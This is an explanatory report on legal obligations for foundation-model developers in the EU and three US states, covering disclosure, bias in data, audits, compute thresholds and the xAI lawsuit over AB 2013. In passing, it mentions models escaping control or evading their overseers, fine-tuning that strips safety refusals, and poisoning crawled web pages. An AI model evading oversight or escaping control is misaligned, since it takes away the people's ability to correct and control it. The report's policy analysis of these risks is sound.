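# Transparency, fairness and recurring safety audits as obligations for developers of powerful foundation models

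## The three obligations and the developers they would cover

A foundation model is an AI model that a company trains on a broad collection of text, images or other data, and that the company and its customers can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Developers are the companies that train these models and are responsible for them. EU law calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models" and their developers "providers". Since 2023, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have proposed three obligations for developers. They would have to disclose how they built a model and what it can do, examine its training data for bias and reduce the bias they find, and submit to repeated independent checks of whether the model is safe and behaves predictably.

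To train a model, the developer gathers an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network then predicts each next token. After every batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the network's parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, to make the next predictions slightly better. After trillions of tokens, the model can write, translate and program but does not yet reliably follow instructions. The developer therefore trains it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which shifts the parameters towards answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The total number of arithmetic operations in all this training is called the training compute. Laws use it as a proxy for a model's power, mainly because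 a developer can estimate it before training begins.

At the end of the process the developer knows a great deal that nobody else does, because it holds the data, the records of the training run, the results of its own tests and any versions it chose not to release. Customers see only the model's answers. Some developers publish the weights, which lets outsiders run and alter the model, but outsiders still cannot tell from the weights what the training data contained, apart from passages the model reproduces. Voluntary disclosure fills part of the gap. In the findings that open its 2025 law, SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislature acknowledged that the major developers already publish their safety plans, but concluded that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently and that reporting had to become mandatory.

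### Article 28b and what became of it

Article 28b of the European Parliament's version of the AI Act combined the three obligations. The European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions (GALA, 2023). The position added a definition of a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and the American state laws later used almost the same words. Parliament's position also placed a series of obligations on developers of these models, which Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) described as perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts.

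Under the text the European Parliament adopted, a developer had to comply before putting a foundation model on the market, whether it sold the model on its own, built it into a product or gave it away under an open-source licence. On transparency, it had to write "extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions for use" for the companies building on the model, keep that documentation available to the authorities for ten years, and register the model in an EU database. Developers of generative models also had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had used for training.

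Under the data clause, developers could use only datasets subject to suitable governance, with measures to "examine the suitability of the data sources and possible biases and appropriate mitigation". The safety clause called for "appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity" throughout the model's lifecycle. Predictability is how well people can foresee a model's abilities, behaviour and failures in use. Interpretability is whether anyone can work out why the model produced an output, and corrigibility is whether people can correct it or shut it down. Developers were to assess these qualities by appropriate methods, such as evaluations (tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) "with the involvement of independent experts".

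That clause required less than it seems to. It mentioned independent experts only as an example, after the words "such as", so a developer could have argued that thorough in-house testing was enough. Article 28b called for tests during the model's conceptualisation, design and development, but it set no measure for any of the six qualities and no interval for repeating the tests. A yearly audit, meaning an independent check of a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, goes well beyond this.

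The final AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, kept nearly all of the transparency obligations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a training-data summary, which now covers all the training content rather than only the copyrighted part. The Act replaced registration of every foundation model with a requirement that developers of the most powerful models notify the Commission. Only those developers must also carry out evaluations, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Act dropped predictability, interpretability and corrigibility from the qualities a developer must achieve, and it includes no general duty to bring in independent experts.

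Of the three obligations, data fairness fared worst. The documentation must cover where the data came from and how the developer curated it, including, where applicable, methods for detecting bias, but describing these methods is a weaker duty than reducing the bias they find. Nothing replaced the earlier rule that developers of foundation models may train only on data examined for bias. The Act has two partial substitutes. First, systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, so the risk assessment of the biggest models could cover large-scale discrimination. Second, the Act has data rules for "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring, but these bind the company that builds the system. Lawmakers have also agreed to postpone the deadline for these rules to 2 December 2027, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *EU AI Act Annex III Delay Confirmed*.

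Three American states legislated on the rest. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, which is a plan for finding and limiting severe risks. Every developer it covers must publish a transparency report with each new model. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 while objecting that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and in March 2026 signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. Illinois enacted its law on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*,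 identify its yearly independent audit requirement as where it goes further than the other two.

None of the three statutes includes a data fairness obligation. Their safety duties concern "catastrophic risk", which all three define as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed by the model without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control. A model that systematically marks down women's job applications falls outside this definition, however many women it affects.

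| Obligation | EU | California | New York | Illinois | US federal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Binding since August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Binding since January 2026 | Enacted, binding from January 2027 | Enacted; first filings January 2027, safety framework January 2028 | Only proposed |
| Data fairness | Documentation binding; no duty to reduce bias in a foundation model's data | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty |
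| Recurring safety audits | Developer's own evaluations binding for the largest models; no independent audit required | No duty | No duty | Enacted, yearly from January 2028 | Voluntary |

*Status in December 2026. The data-fairness row concerns the training data of foundation models, and leaves out general discrimination law.*

"Voluntary" in the federal column refers to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors, as Reuters reported in December 2026. Federal policy also bears on the three state columns, because President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

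### Where the laws draw the line

Article 28b applied to foundation models of every size. The laws that followed all use thresholds, and most of the debate over coverage is about where to set them and what to count.

The EU uses two training-compute thresholds. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. This threshold is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition even at 10^24 operations, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold can fall within it. The higher threshold, 10^25 operations, is in the AI Act itself. Above it, the law presumes that a model matches the capabilities of the most advanced models and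 therefore poses systemic risk.

Why count operations at all? The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but one that combines the size of the model and the amount of data in a single figure that developers can estimate without much trouble. For a standard large language model that uses all its parameters on every token, the estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

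The 6 comes from the work per parameter and token: about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed it reaches. The Commission's example uses Nvidia's H100 chip, with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, at 50% utilisation. On those figures, 16,000 chips would need about 53 days to train the model. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in either method. That margin makes no difference here, because 3.6 × 10^25 operations is more than three times the EU threshold.

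California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The 400-billion-parameter model used little more than a third of that, so its developer must carry out evaluations and risk assessments and report incidents under EU law, but has no obligations under these state laws. The developer would have to train a model of the same size on about 42 trillion tokens to exceed the states' threshold.

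The state laws then sort developers by revenue. Any company that trains a frontier model must publish a basic transparency report when it releases the model, giving the model's intended uses and restrictions, and must report critical safety incidents. The safety framework, the published summaries of risk assessments and the Illinois audit apply only to a "large" frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. California's bill originally set this threshold at $100 million. A California State Assembly analysis lists the increase and the removal of independent audits, which would have started in 2030, among the changes made to answer opponents.

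Revenue is a poor guide to which companies are at the frontier. A laboratory with several billion dollars from investors and no product to sell can train a model with well over 10^26 operations and still owe only the basic report. A company whose sales rise suddenly has until the end of the calendar year before the heavier duties apply. The argument for a revenue test is that audits and paperwork weigh most on small companies, and SB 53's findings include the aim of sparing "smaller companies behind the frontier".

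New York's original test, in the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing, priced at average US cloud rates when training began. The act defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million in total on training such models. This included investor-funded laboratories, but it made coverage depend on chip rental prices. On the Commission's H100 figures, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours. These cost $112 million at $2 an hour but $84 million at $1.50, so a fall in rental prices could exempt a model that would otherwise be covered. The 2026 amendments replaced the test with California's revenue figure, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes.

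### Hard cases

**A small model trained on a large one's outputs.** Developers often use a large model to write the training data for a small one. This technique, called distillation, can transfer much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Suppose a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens written by the 400-billion-parameter model above. Training the small model takes only 1.4 × 10^23 operations. The European Commission doesn't count the computing that trained the large model. It does count the computing used to write the data, including any text the developer discarded, unless the data is publicly accessible, for example because someone else published it. Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token, so 3 trillion tokens add 2.4 × 10^24 operations and the small model stays under the EU's higher line. If the developer kept only the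 best tenth of what the large model wrote, the writing adds 2.4 × 10^25 operations and the small model is over that line.

The state laws count the computing used for the original training run and later tuning, and do not mention the computing that produced the data. Counted this way, the small model is about 700 times below their threshold. New York's original bill had a clause for distilled frontier models, later removed by amendment, but it applied only if the final training run cost more than $5 million. At $2 a chip-hour, the small model's run would have cost around $160,000, so the clause would not have covered it even if its teacher had been a frontier model.

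**Ability gained at the time of use.** Many current models do better on hard problems when they write long chains of reasoning before answering. Our 400-billion-parameter model spends roughly 8 × 10^14 operations on a 1,000-token answer and a hundred times that on a 100,000-token one. None of these operations count as training compute, because both the EU and the states count only the work that goes into making the model, including the reinforcement learning that taught it to reason. New York's first bill would have made developers test whether running a model with "increased computational resources" raised the risk of critical harm, which would have addressed the problem better than any threshold on training. The final law has no such requirement. In the EU, the Commission can at least designate a model as a systemic risk when its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models,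 whatever its training compute.

**A company that modifies another's model** normally counts as a developer in the EU if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model above, that is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the line is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. The European Commission concedes that few modifications use that much today. Its underlying test is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Compute is a bad measure of the change in systemic risk, because fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals to help with dangerous requests with a tiny fraction of the compute needed to reach the line. The state laws are even looser. California and New York define a frontier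 developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, so on the natural reading, a company that makes a modest change to someone else's frontier model is not one.

**Open weights.** The EU exempts developers from most documentation duties if they release a model free of charge, under an open-source licence and with public weights. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a training-data summary. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, so an open model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations does not qualify. The rationale is that open release is itself a form of transparency and helps research. The state laws make no exception for open weights. These laws are weak on what happens after release, when the developer can neither recall the copies nor see what people do with them. The security practices that a safety framework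 must describe cover only "unreleased model weights".

**Unreleased models**

EU duties apply to models placed on the market. The Commission interprets this to include a model that a company uses only in-house, if the company could not supply its customers without that use or if the use affects people's rights in the EU. A bank's in-house model for deciding on loans would clearly qualify. A model that an AI company uses only for its own research may not, even though research on the next model is one of the more consequential uses an unreleased model could have.

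The states go further here, at least on paper. The transparency report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others, but a large developer's safety framework must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model evades its overseers. The large developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of that risk every three months, or on another schedule, and the public has no right to see these summaries. New York's original bill was stricter. It counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for training, development and evaluation, so the developer had to publish a safety plan before that use began. In the final version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), deployment means making the model available to a third party.

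### Moving the line

Any fixed threshold goes out of date as chips improve and more companies can afford large training runs. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) described the EU's 10^25 threshold as a relic of 2023 that tens of models were about to pass, and reported that the Commission had not committed to changing it despite appeals from experts and governments. An internal Commission note did list a review among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Raising the threshold would exempt developers who are no longer near the frontier, but it would also exempt models that regulators thought dangerous enough to watch in 2023 and that are no less capable now.

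The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of Parliament, and it can include individual models below the threshold or exempt those above it. A developer whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model lacks the capabilities the law presumes. The developer must comply while the Commission decides, and cannot cite its own safety measures as grounds for exemption. The state definitions contain no such presumption and depend only on whether a model is over 10^26.

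Outsiders often cannot tell which developers are covered, because many developers do not publish their training compute. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to favour ones that people other than the developer can verify. The first review is due by 1 January 2027, and the department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

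## Disclosing how a model was built

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act divides a developer's disclosures among the regulator, the companies that build products on the model, and the public. The developer must write technical documentation covering the items listed in Annex XI and provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises foundation models. Companies that build on the model receive a shorter set of facts, listed in Annex XII. Only the summary of the training data has to be public. *Foundation Models and the EU AI Act*, a study that coded the Act's 31 requirements for developers of foundation models, found that 27 of them (87%) are disclosures. Developers can limit 26 of those disclosures to their customers and the authorities.

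Developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show how they comply. Signatories fill in a standard documentation form that states who receives the information in each entry. The code also encourages them to consider publishing some of this information. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) think some companies may publish it to stay on good terms with the regulator.

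California's AB 2013 is narrower, because it covers only data, and more public, because everything a developer writes under it goes on the developer's own website. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), since 1 January 2026 anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, or substantially modifies one, has had to post a summary covering twelve topics. The law has no size threshold and no general exemption for open weights, and it applies to releases as far back as January 2022.

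A broader federal bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to set standards for what developers of large models disclose to the commission and to the public about training data, training methods and the collection of users' data. Representatives Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer introduced the bill in December 2023, but it has not become law.

| Part of the disclosure | EU regulators | Companies building on the model (EU) | Public |
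|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Type, origin, amount, how the developer obtained and selected the data | Type and origin | Training-data summary (EU); AB 2013 statement (California) |
| Processing | Cleaning and filtering methods; checks for unsuitable sources and bias | Cleaning and filtering methods | Handling of opt-outs and illegal content (EU); whether and why the developer cleaned the data (California) |
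| Human labour | No separate entry | No separate entry | Short description in the training-data summary (EU) |
| Compute and energy | Operations, training time, energy | Nothing | Nothing |
| Architecture | Design, number of parameters, main design choices | Design and number of parameters | Nothing |
| Known limits | Evaluation results, for the largest models | Enough to understand what the model can and cannot do | Intended uses and restrictions, for frontier models (California) |

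### Filling in the forms

The developer in our earlier example, with a 400-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, starts with the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template has three boxes for the amount of text, and the developer ticks "more than 10 trillion tokens". The next box down covers 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold range. The developer also describes the types of content and the languages, and gives the date of the newest data.

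The developer then lists its sources, and how much detail it must give depends on where the data came from. It must name and link to every large public dataset, meaning a free, downloadable collection that makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets it used for that type of content. If 12 trillion of a model's 15 trillion training tokens came from public datasets, the threshold is 360 billion tokens. A collection of 200,000 books, at 100,000 words each, holds about 27 billion tokens. The developer could describe such a collection in general terms without naming it, even though the books' authors would be among the people most interested in finding it.

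For web pages collected with the developer's own crawler (a program that visits websites and copies them), the template requires the crawler's name, its purpose, the dates, and how it handled paywalls and sites that refuse crawlers. The developer must also list the top 10% of the domain names it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large developer that scraped two million domains would therefore publish 200,000 names, and a small one 1,000. The longer list probably covers most of the text, since a few big sites hold so much of it, but a personal blog or an illustrator's portfolio is likely to be among the other 1.8 million domains. For those, the Commission only recommends that developers answer rightsholders who ask.

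A bigger gap is that the domain list covers only crawling by the developer or on its behalf. A snapshot of Common Crawl, a free web archive compiled by a non-profit, counts as a public dataset, so the developer has to name it and link to it but doesn't have to list its domains. Two developers could train on the same pages and have to disclose very different amounts of detail, depending on who ran the crawler. A rightsholder can search the archive for a page, but the developer may have filtered that page out before training.

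The template requires much less detail about data from private deals or from users. For licensed data, the developer must state that it has licences and whether they cover text, images or something else, but it does not have to name the sellers. It must name other private datasets only if their use is already publicly known. For user data, it must state whether it trained on people's conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and describe those services in general terms. The European Commission tells rightsholders that they will receive "detailed descriptions of both public and private datasets", which overstates what its template requires.

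The form has a separate part for synthetic data, meaning text or images produced by another model. The developer of the 8-billion-parameter model distilled from the large one would have to name the teacher model and link to its summary. If the teacher were an unreleased in-house model, the developer would have to describe it and, where rightsholders might need the information, the data used to train it. Otherwise a company could hide its sources by training an internal model on them first, then training the released model on the internal model's output.

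AB 2013 requires some of the same disclosures, but in less detail. The developer must give the sources or owners of its datasets, the number of data points (ranges and estimates are allowed), and the dates the data was collected and first used. It must also state whether it bought or licensed the data, and whether the data includes personal information or material under copyright, trademark or patent.

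After collecting the data, the developer processes it by removing duplicates, spam and other unwanted text. For this stage, the public part of the EU disclosure covers how the developer respected opt-outs and what it did to keep illegal content out. EU law lets rightsholders opt their work out of text and data mining. The template doesn't require the exact mix of sources. Regulators can get the full account of filtering, including any methods for detecting bias, which the next section discusses.

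People also write example answers for models and rate their outputs. The template puts this work under "other sources", where a narrative description is enough, so a developer doesn't have to disclose where these workers live or what they earn. Neither Annex XI nor AB 2013 has an entry for pay or working conditions.

Compute and energy go to regulators alone. If the developer doesn't know how much energy it used, Annex XI lets it estimate from the computing. For the 400-billion-parameter model, 16,000 H100 chips drawing up to 700 watts each for 53 days would use about 14 gigawatt-hours, before cooling and other equipment. The training-data summary does let outsiders work out a little about compute. A model trained on more than 10 trillion tokens passes the EU's 10^25 threshold if it has more than about 167 billion parameters and uses them all on each token:

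6 × (1.67 × 10^11) × 10^13 ≈ 10^25 operations.

Anyone can do this calculation for a model with open weights by counting its parameters, but the public doesn't have the parameter count of a closed model.

The remaining disclosures cover the model's architecture and known limits. Developers tell regulators and companies building on the model about its basic design and size, and they also give regulators the reasons for the main design choices. For models with systemic risk, Annex XI adds the methods and results of the evaluations that Article 55 requires. The public mostly relies on developers' transparency reports.

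### What a reader learns from a real disclosure

Popular AI considers an illustrator who wants to know whether a model trained on one of their drawings. OpenAI's AB 2013 statement, as Popular AI describes it, sorts the company's data into public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. The illustrator learns that OpenAI uses public material and may also train on what people type into its products, but not which websites OpenAI copied or whether the material included a drawing of theirs. Because the statement covers OpenAI's systems as a group, neither the illustrator nor a customer choosing between two OpenAI models can tell which model used which source.

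EU summaries can vary widely in quality. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) graded the five they could find in January 2026. They broke the template into 242 checks, such as whether the developer gave a contact address. They scored each check 0, 0.5 or 1 and gave the important ones more weight. The combined scores measured transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether someone can find, understand and act on it).

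The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. It followed the template closely and filled in every field, marking those that did not apply. The document Microsoft posted with its Phi-4 model scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The document omitted the section on user data, so readers could not tell from it whether Microsoft had trained Phi-4 on people's conversations. Microsoft had not labelled the document as its legal summary, and Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether the company meant it as one.

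These grades measure how well a developer filled in the form. Bria AI, which trained its image model only on licensed data, got an A for usefulness, although the template requires hardly any detail about licensed data. A high grade also doesn't mean the answers are true, because readers have nothing to check them against unless the developer also publishes the data. Another weakness is that one researcher assigned the scores and a second checked them instead of scoring separately.

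A company that modifies someone else's model reports only the data it added, and links to the original model's summary if there is one. Bielik, from the Polish project SpeakLeash, is a fine-tuned version of a model by the French company Mistral. In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found no summaries from Mistral, so readers of Bielik's summary could learn about the Polish legal and administrative texts used in its training, but nothing comparable about the original model.

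### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best measure of what developers disclose voluntarily is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. The latest edition, published in December 2025, has 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the inputs to a model (such as data, labour and compute), 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use and effects. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it has published enough information.

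Wan and colleagues wrote to 23 companies, and seven submitted reports. The researchers compiled reports for six more from public sources. An AI agent helped by finding material they had missed, along with some that was irrelevant. Two people independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then object or add information, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

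The average score on Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The 2025 edition lists the 17-point drop from 2024 among its key findings, but the drop does not show that secrecy grew by the same amount, because the scoring criteria changed. Only nine indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 came from altering, splitting or merging old ones, often to make them stricter. For example, a company used to get a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now has to list those it specifically trained for. Half as many companies submitted reports in 2025 as in 2024.

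Still, some of the decline is real. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs published its training compute (6 × 10^23 operations), energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it published none of these, although it still had one of the three highest scores.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The gap is widest on inputs, where IBM got all 34 points, Mistral and Midjourney got none, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each got at most three. Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size, languages and subject matter, averaging 15%. They averaged 25% on data about how people use the models and 26% on compute. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. Ten of the 13 companies published none of the key facts about the environmental impact of training. Six, including OpenAI and Google, scored nothing on basic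 facts about the model such as its size and architecture.

Companies were more forthcoming about test results, though often in a form that outsiders can't check. Of the 13 companies, 12 published evaluations of their model's capabilities, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer. Four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose more about capabilities than risks because good capability scores sell the product, while publishing a risk may expose them to lawsuits.

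IBM's score shows that a company can disclose almost everything and stay in business, but it is less clear how far this applies to frontier developers. IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and only $2 million for the final training run. Like Writer and AI21 Labs, which came second and third, IBM sells mainly to other companies. These customers take on part of the risk when they build on a model, so they have reason to want details of the data, and IBM advertises its openness to them. A laboratory that competes mainly on having the most capable model gains less from disclosure and may lose more. Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about compute for the models that probably used the most of it.

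### Secrets, lawsuits and missing records

Developers most often object that their data is a trade secret. In its lawsuit against AB 2013, which Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported, xAI called training datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". It later added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. This is plausible for unusual sources, since a rival that learned of a valuable archive could approach the same owner. It is much less plausible for Wikipedia or Common Crawl, which every developer knows about. The EU template largely follows this distinction, requiring the most about public datasets and very little about licensed ones. It also leaves out the mix of sources and the details of filtering, where much of the know-how lies. As a result, the public learns least about the data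 that developers think most worth paying for.

Lawsuits are probably the stronger deterrent to disclosure. A developer that admits to using a collection of pirated books gives their authors evidence against it, and Anthropic settled one copyright suit for $1.5 billion. Wan and colleagues cite continuing litigation as a reason for secrecy about data. In the EU this is a weak argument against the summary, because one stated purpose of the summary is to help rightsholders enforce their rights. But the risk of lawsuits does explain why voluntary disclosure stalls, since a company that is more open than its rivals attracts suits that they avoid. Requiring all of them to disclose removes most of that disadvantage.

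Detailed disclosure may help attackers. Someone who knows which sites a crawler visits can plant text on them to influence the next model, and someone who knows exactly how a filter works can write text that evades it. The template requires only a general description of measures against illegal content, and developers publish the domain list only after collecting the data, though attackers may still be able to use it to guess where the crawler will go next. Companies have also cited security to justify withholding information where the risk is small. Wan and colleagues point out that Anthropic and Google, which cited security on other indicators, both published enough about how they protect their weights from theft to earn the point for the indicator on that subject.

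Incomplete records are an obstacle to disclosure for older models. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argues that a developer often doesn't know which copyrighted works it used and has no realistic way to find out. That argument is about AB 412, a separate California bill that would make developers identify copyrighted works. It applies less to AB 2013 and the EU summary, which only require information about datasets, sources and domains. For models already on the market before 2 August 2025, the European Commission gives developers until August 2027 to publish the summary and lets them leave gaps if they state and justify them. A company training a model today can keep the records as it goes.

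The training-data summary, at least, seems inexpensive to produce. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* noted in March 2026 that some of the best summaries came from small open-source teams. These teams have simpler supply chains and fewer secrets than Google, so their success doesn't prove that the job is easy for everyone. But a company that can pay for a frontier training run has enough money to complete a six-page form.

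### The free-speech challenge to AB 2013

In the United States, a disclosure law must also comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. It argues that the law compels it to speak about how it builds its Grok models, that the twelve topics are too vague, and that forcing it to publish trade secrets takes its property without compensation. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, the property argument is somewhat stronger because the law applies to systems that companies released before it existed.

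Much depends on how strictly the courts examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. States often fail that test. Courts apply a more lenient test to rules on commercial speech, such as labels and advertising. In March 2026 the federal district judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. The judge treated the disclosures as probably commercial because they give people information they need to decide whether to use a model, according to the ruling quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The trade-secret claim failed for lack of specifics. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals". Mondaq notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their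 statements without going to court.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. The three-judge panel seemed sceptical of xAI's position and brought up recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. As of 28 November the court had not ruled. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for xAI during the lawsuit, so even a clear win for California would leave the constitutional questions open.

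*What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) supports California in the case and compares the training data disclosure to an ingredient label. According to the paper, xAI told the district court that customers don't care about training data. If xAI is right, the disclosures look less like product information and more like forced speech on a public controversy. The Index offers some support to each side. Companies that sell to businesses disclose far more, which suggests that business customers value the information, but there is little sign of similar demand from consumers.

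California's lawyers answer the trade-secret and vagueness claims by stressing that the law requires only high-level descriptions. The more firmly the court accepts this argument, the harder it becomes for the state to object to a statement as general as OpenAI's.

Lawfare expects the Ninth Circuit's choice of test to shape how courts judge transparency laws generally, and Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears among legal experts that a broad ruling for xAI could nullify them. California's SB 53 would be an obvious next target. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* makes the free-speech case against xAI, arguing that governments should have room to require accurate, useful facts about commercial products. The institute exists to defend free speech and had no obvious reason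 to side with a regulator, so its support is more telling than that of groups campaigning for AI regulation.

### Whether disclosure changes behaviour

Supporters of these laws argue that the public has a right to know, and they also expect developers who must describe their practices to improve them. There is fairly good evidence that outside pressure changes what developers disclose, but little evidence that disclosure then changes how they build models.

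Publicity led companies to disclose more, but the effect faded. For the 2024 Index, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and some set up internal procedures for doing so. Some of the disclosures took little effort, such as confirming that they did not use human labour to create data. A year later, seven companies took part, down from 14. One company that declined said its staff were too busy.

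The legal duty to publish a training-data summary had little effect in its first few months, when it carried no penalties. It began on 2 August 2025, and five days later OpenAI released GPT-5 with only a very brief description of its data. Google did much the same with Gemini 3 in November, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found no summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

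The Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August 2026, and more summaries appeared as that date approached. Maynard's *EU AI Act Training Transparency* found summaries on the official template for eleven models from seven providers, now including Google, Meta and OpenAI. By August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* had counted 39, with 20 still missing. The rise from five documents to 39 in about seven months makes it likely that the prospect of fines mattered, although companies also released more models and had more time to prepare.

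The new summaries were often hard to find. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab found some by accident, and OpenAI had put its own on a general help page about the AI Act. The Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash among the models for which the Lab could not find a summary. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission used its new powers for the first time in August, when it asked major developers for information on copyright as well as safety.

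LAION-5B is a huge public collection of links to images that developers have used to train image generators. In 2023 outside researchers found child sexual abuse material among the links, and the organisation behind the dataset withdrew it and later released a cleaned version. Whitmer and Rashkovich cite the discovery as an argument for AB 2013, but it is better evidence for open data, because the researchers found the images by inspecting the dataset itself. Neither an AB 2013 statement nor an EU summary would have revealed them.

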